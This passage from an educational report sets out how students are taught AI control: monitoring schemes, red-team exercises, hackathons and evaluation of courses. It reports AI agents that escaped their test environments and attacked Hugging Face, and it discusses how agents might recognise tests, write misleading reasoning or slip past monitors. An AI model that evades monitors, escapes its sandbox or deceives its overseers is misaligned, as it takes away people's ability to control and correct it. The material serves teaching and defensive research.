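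The new rules deal with that problem more directly. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, on tasks that use tools. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and now makes sure that a serious alarm reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

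The 30-minute rule is an improvement because staff now pause a test when they are in doubt, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. A fast agent can do a lot in half an hour, but a pause within that time would have been soon enough in this case because the attack developed over days. If many severe alarms are false and hard to rule out, the rule will cause many unnecessary pauses, and OpenAI could come under pressure to relax it. In July and August the company was willing to accept such disruption. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

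Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Most of the information about the missed warnings in May and June, and about how well the new rules work, therefore comes from OpenAI. The company had little to gain by inventing missed warnings, so its account of them is probably reliable, but its claims about the remedies deserve more caution.

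### Questions to ask of a proposed scheme

Each cause of failure suggests a question that a student can ask before a scheme goes into use. For the university's agent, the questions and the evidence that would help to answer them might look like this:

| Cause of failure | Question | Useful evidence at the university |
|---|---|---|
| A harm nobody listed | What is the worst the agent could do with each permission, alone or with other agents? | A list by someone who did not design the scheme |
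| A monitor without the ability or context to recognise harm | What would the monitor need to know to see that this action is harmful? | Results on harmful actions that look normal one at a time |
| Safeguards that share a weakness | What single fault would disable two safeguards at once? | A trial with the log switched off |
| Tests unlike real use | How does the test differ from a busy week? | False alarms during exam week |
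| An agent that recognises tests | Would the result still count if the agent knew it was being tested? | Attacks by a copy that the red team has told to attack |
| A misleading chain of thought | Would the scheme work without the written reasoning? | Detection rates from actions alone |
| Reviewers who tire | How many harmful actions do reviewers catch on an ordinary day? | Results from planted imitations of theft |
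| Reviewers who defer to the machine | Can the reviewer disagree with the monitor, and on what basis? | Cases where the monitor was wrong and the reviewer noticed |
| Alarms nobody acts on | Who gets the alarm, what may they stop, and how soon must they do it? | The time from alarm to pause in a drill |
| Safeguards that slow work | Whose work does this delay, and who can switch it off? | A record of every exemption |

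The question about alarms is one of the easiest to test. The university can stage an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the person on duty, and measure how long someone takes to pause the agent.

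## What do students do in a hands-on workshop?

Workshops give students smaller versions of problems that few could stage for real, such as a 2 a.m. alarm at a university. Students work on them through written exercises, role-play, coding assignments and hackathons (events where teams build something in a few days and compete for prizes). These activities range in cost from the price of paper to hundreds of dollars of computing, and they differ in how soon students find out whether they were right.

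### Written exercises

One organiser wrote exercises for a workshop on AI control, assuming that participants would know nothing about it. Most of the exercises were about monitoring, and in many, participants had to work out ideas that researchers had already published. They could then compare their answers with the organiser's, which they generally found helpful.

The last problem, about what an AI company should do after catching one of its AI systems misbehaving, was the favourite. All six people who gave feedback mentioned it, though six is a small number and the last problem was also the freshest in their minds. The organiser agreed with them and would now include more planning of this kind and less detail about monitoring. That seems right for newcomers, because comparing two monitors requires some sense of how monitors fail, while anyone who has worked in an organisation can start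 discussing whether to suspend the agent and whom to tell.

People also wanted to talk in groups, which took up much of the time. The organiser thought some of this was valuable but would shorten it. A couple of people left early, perhaps because the problems were demanding and the schedule was a bit chaotic.

The exercises could include a short calculation. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to steal student records, and the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each one. The agent escapes notice only if the monitor misses all ten, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so even a poor monitor seems likely to catch a long plan. Students should then question the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching each step is independent of the others. If the monitor misses the first step because it doesn't recognise the method, it will probably miss the other nine for the same reason,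 and the agent's chance of escaping notice could be close to 80%.

### Role-play

At the ControlConf conference in Berkeley in April 2026, people played a game in which everyone was both a scheming agent and a monitor. Each player had a secret task, such as convincing someone that one of the talks had never happened. Players earned points for completing tasks and for correctly reporting other players, and lost points for false reports. A reporter from Transformer made one false report early on, and their score fell below zero.

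The game produced some good lessons by accident. About ten players agreed to collude so that they wouldn't have to deceive each other, then discovered that getting them to collude had been their leader's secret task. The reporter had to take a selfie with employees of two different AI companies, and did so by breaking the rule that tasks could involve only other players. People who weren't playing had no reason to report anyone. An instructor could stop the game at that point and ask which of the university's systems would similarly let an agent act without anyone watching.

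The game went on too long, and many players lost interest. They told each other their tasks openly, trusting that the monitors were too sleepy to care. A few patient players took the lead, and one completed ten tasks without getting caught. The game is a memorable demonstration of fatigue, but it is weak evidence about real reviewers, who are paid to keep watching and don't have a party to distract them.

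The game also made suspicion too easy, because every player had a secret task. A class could fix this by giving most players a blank slip. Students would then learn how it feels to search for one schemer among twenty innocent people, and to accuse the wrong person. The game requires only slips of paper, and half an hour is probably enough.

### Coding and replication

To test a real monitor, students have to write code, and someone has to mark it. Harvard's solution was to have students reproduce a published result and then vary it. The trial assignment for applicants worked the same way. Applicants had about two weeks to reproduce a version of a paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, and they could claim back up to $40 for computing (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025).

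For the first project in the course, groups chose one of five papers, recreated a result and changed something, such as the model or the wording of the prompts. The final project could be a longer exercise of the same kind or open-ended research. Each group wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster.

These assignments were meant to be hard to do and easy to check. Recreating a paper's main graph can take days, but a marker can compare it with the original in a minute. Students also had to include a variation, so they couldn't simply run a coding agent on the paper's own code. That protection has probably weakened as coding agents have improved. Harvard let students use AI as much as they liked but expected more ambitious projects.

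The same design would suit a class on control. Students could repeat Redwood Research's early comparison of safeguards with newer models and check whether the safeguards still rank in the same order. For the variation, they could add the strange but legitimate requests that a university gets during exam week and measure how many more false alarms each safeguard raises.

In Harvard's official evaluation, students rated the assignments 4.19 out of 5, above the department's average of 3.79. They rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below average. One group didn't know how closely its reproduction had to match the original and asked the staff shortly before the deadline. Several students wanted the details of the final project earlier. A reproduction is easy to check only after someone has decided how close the results must be. For example, a paper may report that a monitor stopped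 79% of attacks, while a student gets 70%.

Each week, a few students also ran a small experiment and presented it to the class. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak (posting as boazbarak, 2025) was pleasantly surprised by how much they managed in the time, and thought the failed attempts were useful to hear about too. In one experiment, a red team collected prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and a blue team studied whether more reasoning helped the model resist them. Another was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals lead models to lie or scheme. That experiment would be an especially good choice now, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face nine months later while working on tasks that may have been impossible.

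Barak also ran short of time when a group exercise in writing rules for a model's behaviour overran, and he had to postpone that week's experiment. The projects took a lot of staff time, since every group had to meet a teaching assistant and most wanted the same one. Most groups used well under their computing allowance, so a university that copies the course may find it harder to provide teaching assistants than computing.

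ARENA's participants work through prepared exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. In the evaluations week of June 2026, they wrote threat models, built AI agents and designed tests for them, and tried the new exercises on control. They liked the control material, and covering it in more depth was among their most common requests. But only one of the 26 participants chose that week as a favourite. According to ARENA, participants often found the week's exercises less polished than earlier ones and got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track.

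Some of that may be due to the subject. *New ARENA material*, which announces other exercises for the programme, describes exercises that come with tests of the learner's code, so mistakes show up at once. But a test for sabotage can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. ARENA's participants wanted more guidance on this, including what to compare a result with and how to tell whether it is statistically significant. An instructor can help by giving students a simple monitor to beat.

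ARENA used to advise people to do its exercises without an AI coding assistant. In the announcement, it now leans towards recommending one for speed, with work by hand only where that seems worthwhile. In one of its exercises, students have to explain why an experiment failed. This kind of exercise would suit control well, because a coding assistant can write a plausible monitor in minutes. For example, students could be given a monitor that catches every staged theft and have to work out that it does so only because the red team always worked after midnight.

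### Hackathons

A hackathon gives students more time to build something, and often lets them test it against other people's work. Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon 2025 at LISA* (2025) took place in London, immediately after a conference held on 27 and 28 March (*London ControlConf 2025*, 2025). It was open to students and required no experience of AI control, though some knowledge of machine learning, programming or security was helpful.

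*AI Control Hackathon 2026* (2026) advertised the second edition as a remote event on 20–22 March, but it also had local sites. In Sydney, 18 people attended Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon* from Saturday morning to Monday afternoon, with support from the University of Sydney's start-up incubator. The Montréal site drew 19 people and began with dinner and an introductory talk. Teams could design safeguards, attack existing ones, or work with ControlArena, a free set of 14 simulated settings that each combine an ordinary task with a hidden harmful one. They had three days to write a research report, which is a short time for beginners.

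A longer event, HackOS's *AI Control Hackathon*, ran in Montréal from 11 to 18 June. A student-run group organised it with the local organisation Horizon Omega. It had a blue team, a red team and a white team that built new tests for the other two. The rules assumed that a person could review only about 1% of the agent's actions. A monitor's score was the share of sabotage it caught within that limit, so a team couldn't win by flagging everything.

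Every team could measure its work against a ready-made monitor and a fixed set of attacks, which gave the quick feedback that ARENA's participants missed. The basic version was meant to run on a laptop. Halfway through, there was an online session to check that attacks and monitors worked. Teams submitted their code, a two-page report and a three-minute video.

Horizon Omega's *AI Control Hackathon 2026 retrospective* (2026) reports that first prize went to two people who studied when a monitor set to a 1% false alarm rate actually has that rate. The tests were small, so they calculated which thresholds they could justify statistically. They also averaged the scores of three existing monitors. The combined monitor gave harmless runs about 103 different scores, compared with 15 for the standard one, so they could choose a threshold that brought the false alarm rate much closer to the 1% limit.

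The second-placed team had the monitor question the agent. When asked about 47 highly suspicious actions, the agent confessed its hidden aim in 46 cases. But the agent was playing a part for a test, and one with harmful aims of its own might lie. Questioning also did worse than the standard monitor on average, because it raised the suspicion scores of harmless actions too. The third-placed team matched the standard monitor with a quarter of the computing calls, and found that adding more monitors made its results worse.

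These are impressive projects for a week, but they don't show what a beginner could do, since the event wasn't limited to students. About 50 people took part, and only eight teams formed. The four teams that Horizon Omega names had two or three members each, so unless the other four were very large, many people never joined a team. An instructor who uses this format should probably assign the teams.

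### Should students practise attacking?

Students can play the attacker in all these formats, which is useful because testers can otherwise overlook misuse. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined how educators tested AI chatbots they had built. Their tests covered 91% of the ways people later used the chatbots properly, but only 26% of the ways they misused them, such as trying to get answers or have an essay written. The educators had imagined a cooperative student, and university staff testing the maintenance agent might just as easily make the same mistake by assuming that the agent will cooperate.

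Teachers of computer security have long faced the objection that some students will misuse what they learn, which *Pedagogic Challenges in Teaching Cyber Security* (2022) calls an ethical paradox. *The Ethics of Hacking* (Radziwill, Romano and colleagues, 2015) collects cases of student hackers, including one who changed his own grades and another who broke into Canada's tax agency. The second had gone unpunished after breaking into his school board's computers at 14, and his lawyer argued that this had taught him that hacking was acceptable.

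These cases are weaker evidence against teaching than they seem, because none clearly involved skills learned in a class, and the tax agency case is more about the absence of consequences. Radziwill and colleagues reply that people who teach themselves to hack are likely to pay less attention to ethics. They also cite interviews with 206 security professionals, all of whom supported teaching ethical hacking, though these professionals need trained recruits and so aren't neutral. Neither the cases nor the interviews show how often students misuse what they were taught. It seems reasonable to teach attack methods where defenders need them, and to limit what students could take away and misuse.

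In AI control, the risk of teaching a harmful skill depends on the exercise. Students learn nothing dangerous by completing a silly secret task at a party, but learning to disguise sabotage as an honest programming mistake gives them a skill that a dishonest employee could use.

The simplest precaution is to give the agent a harmless secret task, such as putting a particular word in a log or opening the record of an invented student. Students can still learn how a monitor misses things, but the detection rate for a harmless task may not match the rate for a real theft.

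Students can also practise in a closed environment. *Course Material Selection Rubric for Creating Network Security Courses* (2009) describes a proposal to keep hacking exercises physically and digitally separate from the university's network. Or students can work on puzzles made for the purpose. At Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon* (2026), more than forty students from three universities in Singapore built AI agents to solve security puzzles, and teams ranked higher the more their agents solved without human help.

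Closed environments need more care when the attacker is an AI agent, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from one it had tested. A class can avoid this problem by using recordings of earlier runs instead of running an attacking agent. In Montréal, teams could do most of the work on monitors this way.

Anyone who tests a real system needs its owner's permission. *Using Real-world Bug Bounty Programs in Secure Coding Course* (2024) describes students looking for weaknesses through schemes in which organisations invite outsiders to report them. Because students might break a scheme's rules, an expert first gave them a lecture on ethical hacking. Early teaching matters because students often form their own ethical views before their degree has properly covered the subject. A class on AI control should also explain the rules before students attack any system.

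Finally, someone should decide what students may publish. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions for an event where a careless release could do much more harm than in a control workshop. The organisers arranged to review projects before publication and to withhold code and data that would make misuse easier, and they ruled out projects that would have directly tested biosafety measures. A class that attacks a simulated registration system doesn't need all of these precautions. Someone should still read the projects before they go online, partly because developers train AI models on public text, and successful attacks on monitors could end up in the training data.

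### What the instructions change

The instructions a red team receives affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions, gave each to an AI attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five AI models.

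Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Attacks also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger its refusal to cause harm.

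These results may not hold for students. A definition won't make a student refuse, and it may help one who doesn't know what counts as a theft. The figures for examples and definitions also come from only five sets of instructions, which differed in other ways. The more general lesson, that an exercise can't rule out harms nobody told the red team to look for, is more likely to apply. Instructors should give every group the same instructions and keep a copy with the results.

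Feffer and colleagues also set a good example with their own rules. They attacked only models they had permission to attack, which excluded those of several companies that didn't reply to their requests, and they did not publish the full collection of attacks. They also warn that reading the results exposed them to accounts of murder and abuse. An instructor should choose a scenario that doesn't require students to read such material, which is another reason to use student records.

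### A three-hour plan for the university's agent

The following plan is for one instructor and 24 students who have already had an introduction to AI control. It is untested, though most of its parts come from the workshops and games above. It requires printed cards but no computers.

| Time | Activity | What students produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | Introduction and rules | Nothing yet |
| 0:10–0:40 | Threat model | One specific threat per pair |
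| 0:40–1:10 | Alarm arithmetic | The share of alarms that are real |
| 1:10–1:20 | Break | |
| 1:20–2:05 | Card review | Flags, and a count of what reviewers missed |
| 2:05–2:40 | Incident decision | A written decision from each group of four |
| 2:40–3:00 | Debrief | One change to the safeguards, and a way to test it |

Students work in pairs to write a threat model from a one-page list of the agent's permissions. The instructor gives each pair a different kind of harm, because most pairs would otherwise probably choose theft. The harms might include stolen records, changed grades, hidden faults or an outsider's instructions in a bug report. Each pair writes down the harm, who or what could cause it, and what access they would need, then passes the page to another pair, who look for a way to cause worse harm by combining two permissions.

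**Alarm arithmetic.** Every pair has the same monitor, with a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and a month in which the agent takes 2,000 actions. Without knowing it, the pairs have different numbers of harmful actions:

| Harmful actions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 7% |
| 40 | 30 | 39 | 43% |

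When the pairs compare results, they should notice that a month with no harm produces 40 alarms and a month with four harmful actions produces 43. The university couldn't tell those two months apart by counting alarms. The instructor can then say that the staff have time to review only 20 alarms and ask how many harmful actions the staff would find in the second month. If the staff choose alarms at random, they would find about 1.4 of the four on average.

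In the card review, each pair gets a deck of 28 cards. Every card shows a bug report, the record that the agent opened, and its reason for opening it. The pair chooses two more cards from a set of ten harmful ones, on which the agent opened a record it didn't need, and shuffles them into the deck. All the cards are printed so that handwriting can't reveal the harmful ones, and the students on them are invented. The pairs then swap decks and have ten minutes to review them. They don't know how many harmful cards to expect and may flag at most three. As at ControlConf, a correct flag earns a point and a false one loses a point.

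In the second round, the pairs review new decks with a monitor's verdict printed on each card. Each deck has two harmful cards, and the monitor has marked one of them as safe. The class can see whether reviewers catch a smaller share of the harmful cards marked safe than of the harmful cards they reviewed without a monitor. Because the decks are small and the cards differ between rounds, the exercise demonstrates automation bias but doesn't measure it.

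The instructor should also point out that real reviewers would probably be less alert, because 2 harmful cards in 30 is a larger share than in any month in the alarm arithmetic. Even if the class caught all 24 cards planted in the first round, the true miss rate for such cards could be as high as 12%.

In the **incident decision** exercise, pairs join into groups of four and play the registrar, the head of security, a student representative and a representative of the agent's supplier. In the scenario, it is 9:40 on a Sunday evening, two days before the university publishes its results. The monitor has flagged that the agent copied 40 transcripts into a folder it didn't need for any repair. The agent wrote in its log that it needed test data. The group has ten minutes to decide whether to pause the agent, what to preserve and whom to tell.

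The instructor then hands out a second card. The supplier can't reproduce the behaviour, and the registrar wants the agent running again by morning because it was repairing a fault that affects 300 students' grades. The group has to decide what evidence would justify a restart and who may approve it.

A good answer can recommend pausing the agent without settling whether it was misaligned or just careless, since a pause does little harm and a person can repair the most urgent grades. The group should save the logs before anyone updates the agent, and find out whether the transcripts have left the university. The best groups will also remember that the library runs an agent from the same supplier, which may behave the same way.

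**Debrief.** Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that a red team should help people find their blind spots without blame, rather than collect clever ways to break a system. They also want organisations to turn findings into fixes and check that the fixes don't cause new problems. The instructor should therefore spend little time on who won. Each group names one thing that let a harmful card through, proposes a change to the safeguards, and says how the university could test the change and how much staff time the change would take.

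Discussion overran at both Harvard and the newcomers' workshop, so it will probably overrun here too. If it does, the instructor should drop the second round of cards and keep the incident decision, which is closest to the problem that newcomers liked best. The harmful cards that nobody flagged are worth saving for the next class.

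## What do students learn, and how well has it been measured?

Most students who answer surveys about these courses report that they learned a lot, but hardly anyone has tested whether they did. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how well students examine a safeguard before and after a class on AI control. The evidence comes from a class on a related subject and from surveys in which people rate themselves.

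### Judging add-ons for AI agents

The most useful study, from the University of Washington Tacoma, is *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026). It describes a classroom activity about add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do. An add-on contains written instructions for the agent, settings and often a short program. Students who have taken a security course know how to check the program, but the agent also follows the instructions, which can give it much more authority than the program uses. For example, a program might only list files unchanged for a year, while the instructions tell the agent to delete any file that looks unused. The agent decides what "unused" means, perhaps differently each time, and the add-on keeps affecting the agent until someone removes it.

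Students judged three add-ons, each with a harmless program. Each was also useful, because students would simply have turned down a risky add-on that did nothing for them:

- A reminder tool wrote notes about assignments into the agent's own instructions, where they could change how it behaved in later sessions.
- A maintenance tool saved users from repeated requests for confirmation by letting the agent act without asking.
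- A to-do tool kept the agent running after the user had stopped work.

Students worked alone and wrote down what each add-on was for, what it allowed the agent to do and how that could cause harm. They then recommended approving it, requiring changes or rejecting it. After making their recommendations, they ran a scanner that checks add-ons for known risky settings and phrases. It reported one problem with each of the three add-ons, and students could then revise their recommendations. Each add-on had a reasonable fix, such as saving the reminders in a separate file or listing the actions the agent could take without asking.

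Wen and colleagues' main observation was that students who found nothing wrong with the program tended to conclude that the whole add-on was safe. They already knew how to review code, but didn't think to ask what they would be authorising the agent to do. This fits their answers to a survey before the activity, which asked what they would check before approving a new tool. Seven of 11 students would have relied partly on other people's judgement, such as reviews, and five would have checked whether the tool asked for too much access. Only one mentioned reading an add-on's instructions.

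The university's administrator could easily make the same mistake. If a programmer told her that the code in a repair was clean, she might approve the repair without noticing that it also gave the agent permanent access to every transcript.

The observation is plausible but informal. Wen and colleagues give no count of how many students made the mistake, and they didn't collect the worksheets as research data, although the recommendations written before the scan would have shown it. They did survey students before and after. One instructor taught the activity to 12 undergraduates and 10 graduate students, and 11 of the 22 answered both surveys, rating their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5:

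| Statement about an add-on | Average before | Average after | Number agreeing, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can apply an audit to it | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3, then 11 |
| I can identify relevant evidence | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4, then 9 |
| I can explain security concerns using evidence | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5, then 11 |
| I can decide what should happen before anyone installs it | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6, then 11 |

These rises in confidence are large, but confidence was a poor guide to ability even before the activity. Six of the 11 students already agreed that they could decide what should happen before installation, although only one had mentioned reading the instructions. Wen and colleagues suggest that students were relying on their confidence in reviewing ordinary software. Students could still have been overconfident after the class, and people who have just practised an audit would be expected to agree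 that they can apply one.

The written answers are slightly better evidence because students had to produce the idea themselves. Before the activity, seven of the 11 wrote, mostly in general terms, that add-ons can do more than ordinary scripts. Afterwards, six wrote more specifically that an auditor has to check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. But they had just spent two classes on this, so their answers show that they understood the lesson, not that they would remember it when they came across a useful add-on.

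Ten of the 11 said the scanner added something to their own inspection. One learned only from the scanner that a setting would keep the agent running in the background. In class, some students used the scanner's finding to question their first recommendation, while others merely repeated the finding. Repeating it is close to automation bias. The worksheets could have shown how common this was, since students had committed to a recommendation before they saw the finding.

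Another gap in the activity is that all three add-ons needed changes, so a student who required changes every time would always have been right. This matters more for a test than for a lesson. The game at ControlConf had a similar flaw, because every player had a secret task. Four of the 11 students asked for harder or more varied examples, and Wen and colleagues suggest adding some with risky code. Adding a few safe examples would be just as useful. Wen and colleagues plan a larger study in which they will collect the worksheets and test students on new add-ons.

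### ARENA's before-and-after surveys

ARENA surveys everyone on its five-week programme at the start and the end, and publishes the averages. Because it added control material between its two courses in 2026, it is tempting to compare them:

| Self-rating out of 10 | January–February, 29 people, no control material | May–June, 26 people, with control material |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
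| Designing an evaluation | 6.4 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 8.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |

ARENA taught control as part of its evaluations week. Students' self-ratings in evaluations rose by 3.4 points without the control material and 3.6 points with it, a difference much too small to interpret. In interpretability, where ARENA had also added material, the rise shrank from 3.3 points to 2.7, so rises clearly vary between cohorts for reasons that have little to do with the amount of material.

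Even a larger difference would not have isolated the effect of the control material, because the cohorts were not alike. The later cohort had 12 people who held or were pursuing doctorates and four who had worked as software engineers for over a year, while the earlier one had seven of each. The later cohort also rated itself lower at the start, which left more room to improve. ARENA suspects that many of the academics in that cohort came from outside AI safety and were especially aware of what they didn't know. ARENA also added material on several other topics at the same time as the control material. The published results include no rating for control itself, so the averages don't measure how much participants learned about it.

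People's sense of the scale can also change. Suppose someone rates herself 3 at the start and 7 at the end, but now thinks her first rating should have been 5. By her later standard, she gained two points, not four. ARENA asked participants about this. In the later cohort, most thought their first ratings had been about right, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated. In the earlier cohort, roughly equal numbers thought they had underestimated and overestimated themselves. The averages may therefore exaggerate the later cohort's progress by a small but unknown amount.

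Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. The average for the evaluations week, which included control, was 1.3 weeks, the lowest of any week, compared with 3.3 for reinforcement learning. By their estimates, the evaluations week saved them only about two days. This may understate the week's value, because people who could learn something alone often don't. One participant said the main benefit of ARENA was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

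Although participants wanted more of the control material, only one of 26 named the evaluations week as a favourite, compared with four of 29 in the earlier cohort. This is weak evidence against the material, because each person could choose only one part of the programme and people can learn a lot in a week that isn't their favourite.

### Questionnaires at Harvard and in Japan

The surveys of university courses were not designed to measure progress. At Harvard, 44 of Barak's 65 students answered at least part of the official questionnaire. The 35 who rated the course as a whole gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, above the department's average of 3.99. When asked how strongly they would recommend it, they gave an average of 4.37. Of the 32 who answered a question about their future studies or jobs, 18 said the course had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much so". The teaching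 staff's own questionnaire, which 21 students answered, had similar results.

These are good ratings, but 30 students didn't give one. If those 30 had rated the course 3.5 on average, the class average would have been 4.0, about the same as the department's. There is no particular reason to think they were that much less satisfied, and other courses have missing answers too, but the example shows how much an average can depend on students who don't respond.

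Students can also be satisfied with a class on control without learning to find the flaws in a company's safety case, which is the failure that would matter most. One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and gave the class too little time to question its guest speakers. This seems to have been a minority view, since 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about expressing their views on controversial topics felt comfortable doing so. But the questionnaire didn't test whether students could find flaws in a safety case. A class could test this quite easily by giving students a safety case with a known flaw.

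In Japan, 19 of the 35 students answered a voluntary, anonymous survey at the end of the course. Eleven said they had sufficiently achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, five said they had somewhat achieved it, one was neutral, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen were satisfied with the course. Tan and colleagues partly attribute the poor results to some students' weak background in machine learning and to the compressed timetable.

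Of the students who answered, 84% reported at least some success in safety reasoning. Among all 35 students, the share could be anywhere from 46%, if none of the others would have agreed, to 91%, if all of them would have. Tan and colleagues write that the feedback indicates an effective design. That claim is too strong, though they acknowledge that the survey may over-represent satisfied students and can't show what caused any gains. They gave no quiz before or after the course, and nobody marked the final reports blind. They plan to add before-and-after checks and to review students' work against set criteria.

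Only one result was independent of students' opinions of themselves. One group's final project became a paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. That is impressive for a seven-week course, but this was one of seven groups, and it may have been the strongest before the course began.

### What self-ratings leave out

Reliance on self-ratings is a problem throughout research on AI education. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review of 16 scales for measuring how well people understand AI. Only three tested performance, while the others mostly recorded what people believed about their own ability.

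Those beliefs may be only weakly related to performance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) combined three comparisons between people's self-ratings and their scores on tests about generative AI. The correlation was only 0.055, so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The estimate is uncertain because all three comparisons came from one research programme, and the true correlation could well be higher. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures.

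ARENA's participants may still have learned something. The correlation compares different people at one time, while ARENA measured changes in the same people, and someone who always underrates herself can still notice that she has improved. But an employer can't tell from a self-rating of 7.3 whether a graduate could design a sound test of a monitor.

Selection affects these results in two ways. Dissatisfied students may skip the survey, and a third to a half of students didn't answer at Tacoma, Harvard and the Japanese university. The people who enrol are also unusual to begin with. ARENA avoids the first problem by surveying every participant, but it chose its participants for technical ability and an interest in AI safety careers. Six of the 26 people in its later cohort had confirmed full-time jobs in the field by the end, but ARENA points out that all six had received their offers before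 the course started. Two others were in hiring processes that began because they were at ARENA, which is better evidence that the course had an effect.

None of the four surveys had a comparison group. Students might have become more confident simply because they had spent several weeks reading about AI, and anyone who followed the news in the summer of 2026 could have learned about agents escaping their test environments without taking a course. Such surveys often lack a comparison group. For example, *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports students' confidence ratings from the first and thirteenth weeks without one, and rightly describes the results as preliminary and not as evidence of cause.

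All four surveys also ended when the course did, when students remember the most and are probably most enthusiastic. A student who takes a class on control in October may not have to decide what an agent can access until the following summer. No published result from these courses shows what she would remember by then.

### The record in cybersecurity education

Cybersecurity educators have had much longer than teachers of AI control to develop good tests of their teaching, but they often haven't done so. *What Are Cybersecurity Education Papers About?* (Švábenský, Vykopal and Čeleda, 2019) examined 71 papers from two leading conferences on computing education. Fifty of the papers evaluated people's opinions, such as whether students enjoyed an exercise or thought they had learned from it, and 21 measured learning objectively. Only 12 tested students both before and after teaching. The median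 study evaluated about 40 people, and none of the papers linked to usable data.

Crabb, Hundhausen and Gebremedhin (2024), in *A Critical Review of Cybersecurity Education in the United States*, found that eight of 50 papers compared two or more ways of teaching. This makes the field look slightly worse than it is, because 19 of the papers were about which topics to teach and had less reason to compare methods. Six of the ten papers about teaching methods included a comparison, but most of the field's effort goes into new tools and lists of topics.

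Specialised parts of the field have similar gaps. *Cyber Security Educational Games for Children* (2025) found that only five of 57 papers with experiments reported a control group, and that the time between the first and last test was usually short. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (2024) looked at courses that teach students to work out how a chip functions by examining it. Some courses relied on grades or students' own reports, and one had only anecdotes. The most thorough evaluation gave students a quiz with each survey, so instructors could compare what students said they knew with their quiz results. Any student group that already runs a survey could add a quiz to it.

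The most recent review is also the most relevant, because it examines whether people can use what they learned. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography Education for Software Developers*, Shakya, Wijesiriwardana and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight research papers and 15 training courses on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers assessed practical work, and two of those gave criteria for judging whether it was secure. None showed that students could apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar task. One reported scores from four weeks later, but described the conditions too vaguely for the reviewers to count it as evidence that students retained their skills. The course descriptions reported no evaluation of learners, though some providers may have evaluated them without publishing the results.

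*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two better studies whose methods a class on AI control could use. The first compared a redesigned exercise with the one the organisation was already using. The new version took less time and taught people about as much. This comparison measured what the redesign added, whereas a comparison with no training would have shown only that some training is better than none. In the second study, researchers randomly assigned employees to training on fraudulent emails, which ran for several weeks during their ordinary work. The trained group was better at spotting and avoiding such emails.

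### A better test

*Beyond AI Literacy* found no validated test for individuals that covers decisions about permissions, recovery from errors and independent review together, so anyone who wants to test students of AI control will have to write some of the test. The following design is a proposal that nobody has tried.

Students first judge 12 new add-ons or requests for access. Six are safe. Of the other six, two contain a harmful program, two give the agent too much authority and two do both. The cases should come from a different setting than the one used in class, such as a hospital's agent for booking appointments, and include kinds of authority that the class didn't discuss. Otherwise students could do well just by remembering that writing to the instructions file is bad.

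The safe cases are there to distinguish good judgement from general suspicion:

| | Risky cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| After, if students judge better | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| After, if students are only more suspicious | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Students in the bottom two rows might leave the class equally confident. But the suspicious students would also reject half of the safe requests, and colleagues would soon find a way around those rejections. Students should record how sure they are of each answer so the instructor can see whether their confidence rises with their accuracy.

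Each student then writes a threat model for one of the new cases and proposes a safeguard. Two people mark it without knowing who wrote it, or whether the student wrote it before or after the class. They give up to two points for each part:

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "The AI goes wrong" | "A data leak" | "Patients' addresses leave the hospital" |
| Cause | Nothing stated | "A hacker" | "The agent obeys instructions hidden in a patient's email" |
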